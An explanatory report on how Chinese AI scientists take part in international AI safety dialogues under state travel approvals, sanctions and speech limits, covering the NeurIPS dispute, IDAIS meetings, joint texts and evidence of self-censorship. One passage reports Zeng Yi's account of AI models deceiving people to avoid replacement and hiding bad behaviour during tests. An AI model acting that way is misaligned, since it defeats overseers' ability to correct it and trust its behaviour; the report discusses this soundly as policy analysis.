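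Wang sees a pattern of discrimination. Besides the IEEE case, he cites an accusation that NeurIPS refused an accepted paper in 2025 because of its Russian authors' affiliations. He also cites two leaks of confidential reviewing data from the 2026 ICLR and ACL conferences, which he says affected Chinese researchers most. The leaks are poor evidence of targeting because, as Wang notes, Chinese researchers account for the largest share of submissions and reviewing, so an accidental leak would also affect them most. The Russian case, if true, suggests that NeurIPS was enforcing sanctions before it wrote the rule into its handbook.

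### What happened after the apology?

CAST had not changed its position when The Wire China reported on the dispute in April, and there seems to be no later announcement of a change. Its original complaint was only partly resolved, because NeurIPS still applies US sanctions. The boycott also served to promote Chinese conferences, and the apology did not affect that purpose. According to the unnamed former NeurIPS reviewing manager, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make the conferences more competitive. In its statement, CAST had already redirected its NeurIPS travel money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars".

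The CCF probably did not carry out its threat. Shanghai Jiao Tong's deadline list still shows NeurIPS in the CCF's top category, but the list is undated and may predate the dispute.

As of 5 December, the day before the conference opens, there is no public breakdown of 2026 submissions by country, and attendance is not yet known. The number of Chinese papers alone will be a poor measure of the boycott, because total submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, so China's number could rise even if many researchers stayed away. China's share of the total would be more useful, as would a comparison with conferences that had no such dispute.

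At least one prominent scientist from mainland China is due to speak. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, will give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). 网易 celebrates Liu as the first scholar working at a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, and presents the invitation as a chance for Chinese institutions to take part in international debate. A Chinese news site would be unlikely to do this if attending had become unacceptable. But Liu spent more than twenty years at Microsoft Research and now runs an institution, so he can take risks that a doctoral student can't.

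### Is NeurIPS a good guide to forums on AI risk?

The dispute is a limited guide to smaller forums on AI risk, because much of the pressure came from a NeurIPS paper's value to a career, which CAST and the CCF could threaten to reduce. They lack similar leverage over a professor who attends a closed dialogue or signs a joint statement, since neither usually counts as a research achievement.

Large conferences also need general rules, which anyone can read and criticize. The host of a 30-person dialogue invites each guest separately. If an American host leaves out a Chinese laboratory after talking to a lawyer, the laboratory may never learn why, and nobody will call for a boycott. Mistakes like the one in the NeurIPS handbook may last longer in small forums.

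The NeurIPS dispute arose from a rule the organisers had written, not from what anyone wanted to say. The conference's papers are mostly technical, but the rule could still cause difficulty for a researcher with a harmless subject and permission to travel. The same could happen at a forum on AI risk if its host publicly excluded a Chinese institution.

However, the boycott does not seem to have spread to such forums. In April 2026, weeks after CAST's announcement, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed the IDAIS statement in London, and Tsinghua publicised their signatures.

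## How do scientists and organisers work within these limits?

Organisers of AI dialogues can make it easier for Chinese scientists to attend by holding meetings in China with a Chinese partner, and easier for them to speak by keeping the talks off the record. Drafting a text jointly and using familiar official phrases make it safer for them to endorse it. Scientists whose universities require foreign-affairs approval still need it, and most of these measures make the meeting somewhat less independent or open.

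The fullest practical advice is in the 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues. They based it on handbooks for Track II diplomacy, their own experience and a few earlier meetings, including the Pugwash Conferences and the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering. They had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. One of the three, Fynn Heide, also helped to develop the first IDAIS meeting and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the nonprofit FAR.AI. Because Heide worked on both the guide and IDAIS, the fact that IDAIS follows much of the guide's advice is not independent evidence that the advice works.

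### Getting people into the room

An early invitation with a full agenda gives a Chinese university time to complete its reviews. Meeting at about the same time each year also helps. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its digital economy dialogue in October 2024 and again in late October 2025, so members could guess when the next round would be.

Agreeing on the agenda early can also prevent a wasted meeting. In the Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass called the US-China government talks on AI in May 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. But AI changes so fast that an agenda fixed three months ahead may be out of date by the time of the meeting. A detailed agenda also gives a cautious administrator more to object to.

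A Chinese co-host can vouch for the event to Chinese employers and officials, and deal with the local rules on conferences. IDAIS has used several arrangements:

| Meeting | Partner | Contact with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | No Chinese host, but two of the four conveners were from Tsinghua | Timed to precede the British AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | Met senior Chinese officials on the second day |
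| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute, a US think tank | Policymakers joined on the second day |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Met senior Chinese officials after the technical talks |

A co-host also gains influence over the guest list. Andrew Yao, one of the main conveners of IDAIS, is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute. The China-U.S. Green Fund was the Chinese co-convener of the digital economy dialogue, and its chairman led the Chinese delegation. A partner can create legal problems too. The US government put BAAI on the Entity List a year after BAAI co-hosted the Beijing meeting.

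When a meeting is held in China, mainland guests do not need a travel application, an official passport or a foreign visa. Since 2026, meeting there has also been the surest way to include AI specialists who need the state's permission for any foreign trip. However, some American guests then face restrictions on travel or funding, and China has a symbolic advantage as host.

Guest and colleagues suggest meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both the US and China. Chinese scientists would then not need a US visa, though they would still need Chinese approval to travel. Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people from other countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. But most countries with many leading AI experts are American allies. Of the ten countries that produced the most AI research, India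 was the only one besides China and the US itself that was not a clear US ally. A broad guest list could therefore leave the Chinese participants feeling outnumbered.

Meeting by video avoids the travel problem, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue did this during the pandemic. But Chinese universities may still require approval, and video calls leave out the meals and excursions that the guide recommends for building trust. Participants may also worry more about being recorded.

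### Making it safer to speak

Off-the-record rules reduce the risk that people at home will attack a scientist for a remark. The October 2025 digital economy meeting followed such rules but still published an agreement. The agreement lists the delegates and describes what "both sides" accepted, but it doesn't attribute any view to a named person. For instance, it reports that "Chinese participants" saw Beijing's rare earth controls as a response to American export restrictions, but not how many of them said so.

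Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers could publish the names of only the attendees who would benefit from publicity, and state that the list is incomplete. They think hiding attendees from governments is neither possible nor desirable. Confidentiality therefore protects a Chinese scientist from a public campaign much better than from an employer or a ministry.

Secrecy also makes a meeting less accountable. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, invited journalists. He thought their presence had stopped people from dismissing the conference as a secretive group of scientists imposing their conclusions on everyone else.

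Speaking in a personal capacity is meant to keep a scientist's views separate from those of their employer and the state. The guide advises facilitators to say that all participants represent only themselves, and to steer them away from discussing the broader relationship between their countries. Otherwise officials may think the participants are conducting foreign policy without permission.

The drawback is that no participant can promise anything, and a scientist may sincerely support a safety measure that their laboratory then ignores. The guide recommends explaining from the start how little influence some participants have, so that colleagues don't feel betrayed. A disclaimer also doesn't oblige anyone in China to treat a university president's words as a private opinion.

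Organisers also try to avoid political trouble by keeping to technical questions. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, argue that scientists can "help depoliticize the dialogue" by working on safety benchmarks and testing methods. Sun Chenghao works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Guest and colleagues add that technical problems more often have a clear right answer, and that solving them together may make later policy discussions easier.

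*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out technical work on subjects such as assessing loss-of-control risks and building secure facilities for testing models. A scientist can support this research without saying which government should give way to the other.

But people are most likely to leak something in technical discussions. The guide suggests banning technical specifics and concentrating on concepts, which leaves scientists with a fairly narrow range of safe subjects. Politics may still enter the discussion. The Pugwash organisers presented their meetings as scientific, yet historians found that participants could not put aside their national loyalties, although the scientific ideal helped preserve goodwill.

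The choice of "less sensitive" subjects can also be questionable. The digital economy agreement counts biotechnology among them and recommends joint research on AI models for it, but R. David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue told the Brookings podcast that AI-assisted bioterrorism worries both countries.

### Agreeing on a text

Joint drafting lets Chinese participants remove foreign framing from a text before their names appear on it. In the October 2025 agreement, the two delegations recorded that they used the word "safety" differently and that *anquan* did not match the American idea of AI security. They left those differences in place and proposed making the two countries' test methods compatible, which they thought more realistic than uniform standards.

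Each side also made an awkward admission. The Chinese side acknowledged that retaliating with rare-earth controls could reduce China's market share, and the American side acknowledged that such controls affected US chip and defence companies. The text includes a request that Washington consider easing conference visas for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors. A Chinese delegate could defend this document at home more easily than one that only criticised Beijing.

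Such bargaining takes time and can weaken the wording. Guest and colleagues suggest handing a question to a small working group if a meeting is deadlocked over it. They also recommend translators who understand machine learning, because subtle mistranslations of Chinese documents have misled Americans about China's AI policy.

Using official wording also protects signers. In February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association presented a text in Paris that endorses "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, and puts the UN at the centre of AI governance. The text, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, also calls for scientific agreement on red lines and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The official phrases make these newer ideas easier to present as part of Chinese policy.

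They also make the text harder to interpret. A foreign reader may dismiss all of it as slogans, or may not know which parts the drafters cared about. The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for the most dangerous systems, while the Chinese version calls for early warning about them without mentioning thresholds.

Sometimes more Chinese companies sign a domestic text than an international one. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign a set of safety commitments for developers of advanced AI, though two others joined later. An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then produced a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Some of them may have signed because a ministry backed it, so the larger number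 doesn't prove greater enthusiasm for safety.

If signing were optional, a scientist could take part in the discussion without endorsing every sentence of a statement. There seems to be no public example of an AI dialogue that explicitly offered this choice, and the IDAIS lists don't show how many people attended without signing. The guide suggests a similar approach, publishing a summary only if participants are comfortable with it and naming only some of them. But a text with fewer names attracts less attention, and outsiders may guess at why a well-known guest is missing.

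The digital economy agreement lists delegates instead of signatures, which gives a delegate no visible way to opt out.

Briefing officials can reassure them that a meeting's participants have nothing to hide, and it gives the scientists a chance to influence policy. The 2024 Beijing meeting included such a briefing. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* quotes Yoshua Bengio calling that meeting "an extraordinary opportunity" to bring together Chinese and Western experts. Much less is known about briefings held before meetings. An American team met Pentagon officials before a 2024 dialogue in Thailand, but Chinese participants have published no comparable accounts.

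People who expect to see officials the next day may hold back during the discussion. Foreign guests also risk criticism at home for lobbying a rival government.

### Why did Chinese experts create their own AI safety body?

The China AI Safety and Development Association gives its experts a recognised Chinese organisation to speak for, so they don't have to join a foreign initiative as individuals. The idea developed after Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, describe how the founders made the idea acceptable in China.

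At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. The following month, the Party's leadership included an AI safety supervision system among its goals for the next five years. Supporters could then present an institute as something the Party wanted, although the Party's document did not mention one.

Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up their own organisations, and people created websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The solution was a network that includes Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose one group over the others and each member kept its existing work.

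One surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development to balance the safety experts.

The name also suits two audiences. "Safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese, perhaps to emphasise safety abroad while keeping to the government's priority at home, which is economic growth from AI. The Chinese name calls the body a "network" (*wangluo*), but the English name uses "association", perhaps to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States led at the time.

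When the association launched, Fu Ying wrote in a Hong Kong newspaper that it had government support. This gives foreign governments someone to contact. It also gives Chinese experts a reason to discuss catastrophic risks abroad, one that is easier to explain to an employer than a personal invitation. And it allowed China to take part in discussions outside the UN without making the association a government agency.

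But the association shows few signs of testing models or regulating companies at home, and its exact relationship with the state is unclear. Its members also have Chinese interests to defend. In the same article, Fu disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models, a field in which Chinese companies are among the leaders. And because BAAI is a member, American organisations may hesitate to work with the network. Other countries have more freedom to cooperate. Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on testing AI models for weaknesses.

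### How did the 2026 government dialogue give experts cover?

Chinese experts take less political risk when they discuss a subject that their president has just raised with the US president. During Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks for about two years.

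Several Chinese experts published proposals around the visit. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises them in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested narrower projects, such as joint exercises and exchanges on testing. Xiao's colleague Sun thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was also unrealistic and wanted red lines that both countries could accept.

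Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed sharing incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that only the United States had written. Cai also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict scientific exchange and the movement of talent. Cai probably meant Washington, but the warning applies equally to China's own travel controls.

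These experts published their pieces between 11 and 14 May, before the Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement, so they were not simply repeating an announcement. They had some official encouragement, though. China's ambassador in Washington had already said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", and the Party newspaper People's Daily had described AI safety as a shared challenge.

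Months earlier, in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called at Davos for the government talks to resume, and in February Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Some well-placed experts can evidently speak before an official diplomatic opening, and may even help to prepare one. A junior computer scientist would be less sure of what they could safely say.

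The opening widened in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments first discussed AI together as part of their trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a channel for AI incidents and another dialogue in November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

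During that visit, Sun told China Daily (*Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks*, 2026) that both countries risked losing control of AI agents. He said officials should decide which incidents to report to each other and which departments would be responsible. Naming the departments would also help experts, who may find it hard to know whose approval matters most because the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side in 2024, whereas the September discussion took place within trade talks.

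In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution stressed the value of a "green light from the top in China" for official talks. Unofficial talks probably benefit too, because a professor who applies to attend a workshop on AI incidents can now say that the two governments have agreed to discuss the same subject.

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue had begun. There seems to be no published account of what a November session covered.

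This cover has limits. In May, Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That purpose would not help a Chinese scientist who wanted to discuss surveillance or the army's use of AI. The cover could also disappear if relations worsened, and it has not made travel easier. Bloomberg reported the new approval requirement for AI specialists a week after the Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue, and reported its extension to some relatives two days after Xi returned from Washington.

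### Do these practices favour insiders?

One objection to these practices is that organisers keep inviting the same trusted people. They have a reason to, since a guest who fails to get permission leaves an empty seat. Xu and Sun complained in 2024 that most participants in unofficial AI dialogues were foreign-policy and military professionals, and that too few were scientists or people from industry.

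IDAIS has addressed part of this complaint. Most of its participants are scientists, and the Venice signers included assistant professors from Tsinghua and Peking University and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, though these are still among China's best-connected institutions. Guest and colleagues reply that people who meet repeatedly build stronger relationships and learn the rules of the dialogue, while newcomers bring new contacts. They leave the balance to each organiser. This is a good reason to invite some regulars, but it does little to help an able researcher at a provincial university whom no organiser knows.

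Joint texts can contain specific proposals, so the complaint that they are bland is only partly fair. The October 2025 agreement has plenty of cautious language about continuing to discuss matters of mutual concern, but it also proposes that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres and that leading laboratories should hold a dialogue on loss of control. The delegates had no power to carry out these proposals.

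Organisers also say that a text is only one result of a meeting. Edelman argues that officials lack the time for long exploratory discussions and need outsiders to develop ideas for them to adopt or ignore. That may be right, but people who weren't there can't check how useful a private conversation was.

The most serious objection is that the state can choose who speaks for Chinese science, by refusing permission or by working through a co-host. Guest and colleagues don't think organisers should exclude people for having close government ties, though they accept that foreigners may interpret what these people say differently. They recommend inviting guests with good connections to the groups a dialogue hopes to influence. This makes sense if the aim is to get an idea to Chinese decision-makers, but much less if it is to learn what Chinese scientists think when no official is involved.

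The guide favours having several kinds of forum, which would reduce the influence of any one host. The October 2025 delegates also wanted more AI companies in the dialogues, so that officials would not be talking only to each other. Some company specialists now need permission to travel, so an organiser who follows this advice may have to hold the meeting in China.

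## Do the limits change what is said, or only who takes part?

Leading Chinese scientists warn about severe AI risk in similar terms at home and abroad, so the limits don't seem to have softened that message for foreigners. The limits probably make criticism of Chinese policy and companies rarer. Their effect on who takes part is harder to judge, because most published participant lists predate the strictest travel controls of 2026.

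### Absence, silence and insincerity

Because of the limits, some scientists may not come to a forum, some may come but avoid certain subjects, and some may say things they don't believe.

Absence is the easiest effect for organisers to measure, because they know whom they invited and who accepted. If fewer company researchers accepted after May 2026 while professors kept coming, the new approval requirement would be a likely cause. But organisers rarely publish these records, and the reasons people give for staying away are unreliable. Some scholars who withdrew from the 2022 Asian studies conference under pressure cited "medical reasons". People also stay away for other reasons. Zhang found complaints that foreign contacts do not count in Chinese academics' career evaluations, so the work may be "all the efforts for nothing".

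A machine-learning specialist who never mentions surveillance may be avoiding the subject or may have nothing to say about it. To tell which, a researcher would need records of the same scientist facing the same question in different settings. If someone often wrote about a subject in Chinese but never discussed it in front of foreigners, that would suggest avoidance. But confidentiality rules keep most of the useful records private.

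Insincerity is the hardest to detect because a scientist who repeats the official line may agree with it. Private messages would be good evidence, as would testimony from scientists who have since left China.

An anonymous survey could also help if it used a list experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would see four harmless statements, and the other half would see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have publicly supported a view on AI that I do not hold." Everyone would report only how many statements were true of them. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the second group would have agreed with the sensitive statement, but nobody could tell which ones. No one seems to have done such a study of Chinese AI researchers.

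### What have Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Huang Tiejun said?

Zeng Yi has left the clearest record in both languages. On 12 May 2023 the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao published an interview with him in Chinese about why he had signed the foreign letter calling for a pause. He said a six-month pause was "necessary" (必要的) but too short to deal with the risks, and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

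He did not mention extinction in that interview, but he did two months later, speaking in English at the UN Security Council. According to MIRI, he added that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In an interview published in English in March 2024, he said superintelligence would see people "as humans see ants".

By 2026 Zeng was almost as blunt at home. On 9 January the Party newspaper People's Daily printed an interview in which he called "alignment failure and loss of control" (对齐失败和失控) the central risk of superintelligence. He said it would be better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into a disaster it could never recover from. The interviewer, one of the paper's commentators, opened by asking why so many people had signed the superintelligence statement, and did not criticise them.

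An English version appeared a month later as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The English excerpts keep the warning about "catastrophic consequences" but omit the sentence about alignment failure and loss of control. They also leave out Zeng's account of models that deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid bad behaviour during tests.

The two versions also assign responsibility differently. In Chinese, Zeng says that "developed countries" with advanced technology (掌握先进技术的发达国家) have a special duty to prevent reckless development. The English version says "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China. China calls itself a developing country, so the Chinese wording leaves it out. Chinese readers got a stronger warning about the technology and sharper criticism of other countries. But China Daily's editors probably chose the excerpts, so the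 differences are weak evidence of how Zeng himself adjusts what he says to his audience.

Yao's own words in Chinese are harder to compare, but he has given similar warnings in China and abroad. In July 2025 he told a Chinese news outlet in Shanghai that AI safety was critical because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). In April 2026 he signed a statement in London that mentions "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems". Tsinghua University posted the Chinese text, which contains the same warning. The Chinese is slightly stronger on cyberattacks, saying that some damage is now hard to avoid (难以避免), while the English says it "is now likely".

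Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, has been less consistent. He signed the 2023 pause letter, and in Beijing in 2024 he joined foreign scientists in calling for a ban on several kinds of dangerous AI system. But the newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a mid-2025 interview in which he said the right response to the risks was to speed up defences rather than slow AI down. Huang may have adapted his message to his audience or changed his mind. Or he may see no conflict, since a ban on a few systems would still allow the rest to advance quickly.

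When a scientist says the same thing at home and abroad, foreigners are not getting a special message. Logogram makes this argument about Huang and two other senior scientists, whose warnings appear mostly in Chinese sources, including many speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. This consistency doesn't prove that the scientists believe what they say, because they face the same employers and Party rules in both places. If their statements differed, that would show that someone had changed the message, but not which version was sincere.

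Statements scientists made before AI safety had official approval are better evidence of sincerity than later ones, because scientists had less official favor to gain by making them. The Carnegie Endowment study traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Huang co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2021, three years before the Party's leadership called for AI safety supervision.

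Spending is another useful test of whether speakers mean what they say. Logogram notes that Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of China's best safety research, while BAAI has produced little, although its chairman, Huang, has called for investing as much in managing risks as in development. This doesn't show that Huang is insincere, since he may not control the budget. Logogram also suggests that some experts may talk about safety mainly to look like farsighted members of a global elite, a motive unrelated to political pressure.

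### Who took part before and after the controls?

The table divides the evidence at 28 February 2025, when the press reported the travel advice, and 26 May 2026, when it reported the approval requirement for company specialists. It counts people at mainland institutions, plus Fu Ying.

| Period | Events abroad | Events in China |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February 2025 | 15 of 50 signatures at IDAIS meetings in Oxford and Venice | 13 of 24 at IDAIS in Beijing |
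| 28 February 2025 to 25 May 2026 | At least 2 signers at IDAIS in London; 4 of 14 steering members for the Singapore Consensus | 14 of 32 at IDAIS in Shanghai |
| Since 26 May 2026 | No comparable list | No comparable list |

The advice of early 2025 does not seem to have kept the best-known academics at home. Xue Lan and Yao both spoke at a side event of the Paris summit that February, according to AI Safety in China. In May 2026 they were on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus, along with Zhang Yaqin and Zhou. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also lists Brian Tse of the Beijing-based Concordia AI, which would bring the total to five of 14 members. Serving on the committee doesn't prove that a member travelled to Singapore, though.

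Work on an expert report is even weaker evidence about travel, because people can do it from home. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, lists Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zeng as contributors. Meetings in China also continued. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations helped convene a digital economy dialogue in Beijing, the eighth in its series.

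These lists would barely show the effect of the 2026 controls, because they mainly targeted company staff, and only one company employee had signed an IDAIS statement abroad before the first reported controls.

The dialogues depend heavily on a few people. Six people account for 19 of the 42 mainland signatures on the first four statements, according to the IDAIS lists. They are Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng, Xue, Fu Ying and BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang. But seven of the 14 mainland signers in Shanghai were new.

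### Can surveys measure self-censorship?

No one seems to have surveyed Chinese AI researchers about what they leave out when they talk to foreigners. The existing studies cover other people, and their results are hard to apply to AI forums.

In 2018 two political scientists, Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex, surveyed more than 500 scholars who study China. They described repressive experiences as "a rare but real phenomenon", according to Quartz's *A new study shows the growing perils for academics researching China*. These scholars may need access to China's archives or people, whereas a computer scientist employed in Beijing has different things to lose.

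A study of academics in China found that many encouraged students to think critically despite bans on discussing subjects such as press freedom. Times Higher Education's *Chinese academics promote dissent despite crackdown* (2017) calls their approach "obedient autonomy", which suggests that outward compliance can hide a good deal of independence. However, lecturers may say things to students that they would not say to a foreign delegation.

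Zhang's Leiden study found that Chinese scholars usually criticise the rules on foreign exchange indirectly, for example by saying that opening up has had limited success and then suggesting reform. A reader who looked only for open complaints would therefore underestimate the discontent. The study has no figures on self-censorship.

People who fear the consequences of speaking may also be afraid to answer a survey about it. After a survey on academic freedom in Singapore, the public health researcher Rayner Tan said in Rice Media's *The Survey On Academic Freedom Raises As Many Questions As It Answers* that academics with no problems may not bother to respond, which makes a country look less free, while frightened ones may hide their problems, which makes it look freer. The Singapore survey also excluded science and engineering faculties, so it would have missed most AI researchers.

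Self-censorship is also common outside China. Times Higher Education's *'Fear and intimidation' hurt campus free speech* (2024) reports an international survey of university staff in which 77% said free speech on campus had declined in their country over the past decade, and most admitted censoring themselves. However, they feared students and colleagues, who cannot impose exit bans as the Chinese state can.

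### Is the effect on AI safety small or large?

The best argument for a small effect is that loss of control over AI is now an officially acceptable subject. People's Daily probably would not have given Zeng so much space otherwise. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign-policy think tank, cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear and biological crises. A scientist who gives the same warning abroad is repeating what an established Chinese institution has already said.

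In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argues that political limits greatly affect debate within China. Wang says experts can advise the government within permitted bounds but cannot put independent pressure on it. The state has censored articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". Complaints about scams and lost jobs are easier to publish.

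Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, went beyond those limits. Lao criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019, and later warned that a national system of online identification would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account, and state media attacked Lao. Yao, also at Tsinghua, warns of even greater dangers without any reported trouble. Lao was criticising the state's own use of technology, so the target of the criticism seems to matter more than its severity.

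The published record fits this explanation. In 2023 Zeng told Wen Hui Bao that AI companies were all building large models while few people talked about how to prevent the risks, but he did not name a Chinese company. The articles around his interview criticised OpenAI for refusing to slow down and described how a Chinese firm had made a Meta model fail, but did not single out a Chinese model for criticism. This could also be because the leading models were American at the time.

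*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises four Chinese pieces that show a similar pattern. One objects to rules that only the United States would define, but none of the summaries includes any criticism of a Chinese policy or company. The pieces were about diplomacy around a presidential visit, when experts anywhere might avoid embarrassing their own side.

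The claim that foreigners hear only approved voices is plausible but harder to test. Even if it is true, the selection doesn't necessarily make Chinese scientists sound calmer than their colleagues, because organisers of safety dialogues tend to invite people who worry about AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* compares students at elite Chinese universities, who had no reason to please a foreign organiser, with American adults and finds the students less keen on a pause. Students are not scientists, but the result gives reason to doubt that the signers of joint statements represent Chinese opinion.

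### Do scientists elsewhere need permission to speak?

Many other governments also restrict travel or speech by their current or former employees. Staff of US government laboratories need approval for official trips abroad, and former intelligence officers must submit their manuscripts for review. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped this review, even though the government did not claim the book contained secrets. In Canada, federal scientists complained for years that they needed permission to talk to journalists. After a change of government, their union won a written right to speak about their research.

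Companies also control what their staff say. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. An American laboratory's engineer might therefore be as evasive about an unreleased model as an engineer at DeepSeek.

The penalties and the ways to challenge them differ more than the need for permission.

| Speaker | Possible penalties | Ways to challenge them |
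|---|---|---|
| US government scientist | Discipline or dismissal; prosecution for revealing classified information | Appeals and independent courts, though the constitution gives little protection to statements made as part of the job |
| US company employee | Dismissal, a lawsuit or lost shares | Independent courts, the press and a move to a competitor |
| Scientist in China | Refused travel, workplace or Party discipline, prosecution over secrets, or an exit ban | Internal appeals and some legal challenges, but courts answer to the Party |

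There seems to be no public case of a Chinese court ordering a university to let a professor attend a foreign event.

Some Chinese scholars want stronger protection for whistleblowers than Western law provides. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) describes a draft AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would impose a penalty of at least twelve months' wages for retaliating against employees who report safety concerns. The EU's AI Act protects a narrower range of reports, and the United States is still debating such protections. But the Chinese draft is only a proposal, and reporting a danger through a company's own system is very different from describing it to foreigners.

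Travel rules also differ, though less than they appear to. Americans with security clearances generally need approval even for private trips abroad, and the US government can revoke a passport on national security grounds. But people accept the approval requirement when they apply for a clearance, whereas the company specialists on China's approval list may never have agreed to anything similar.
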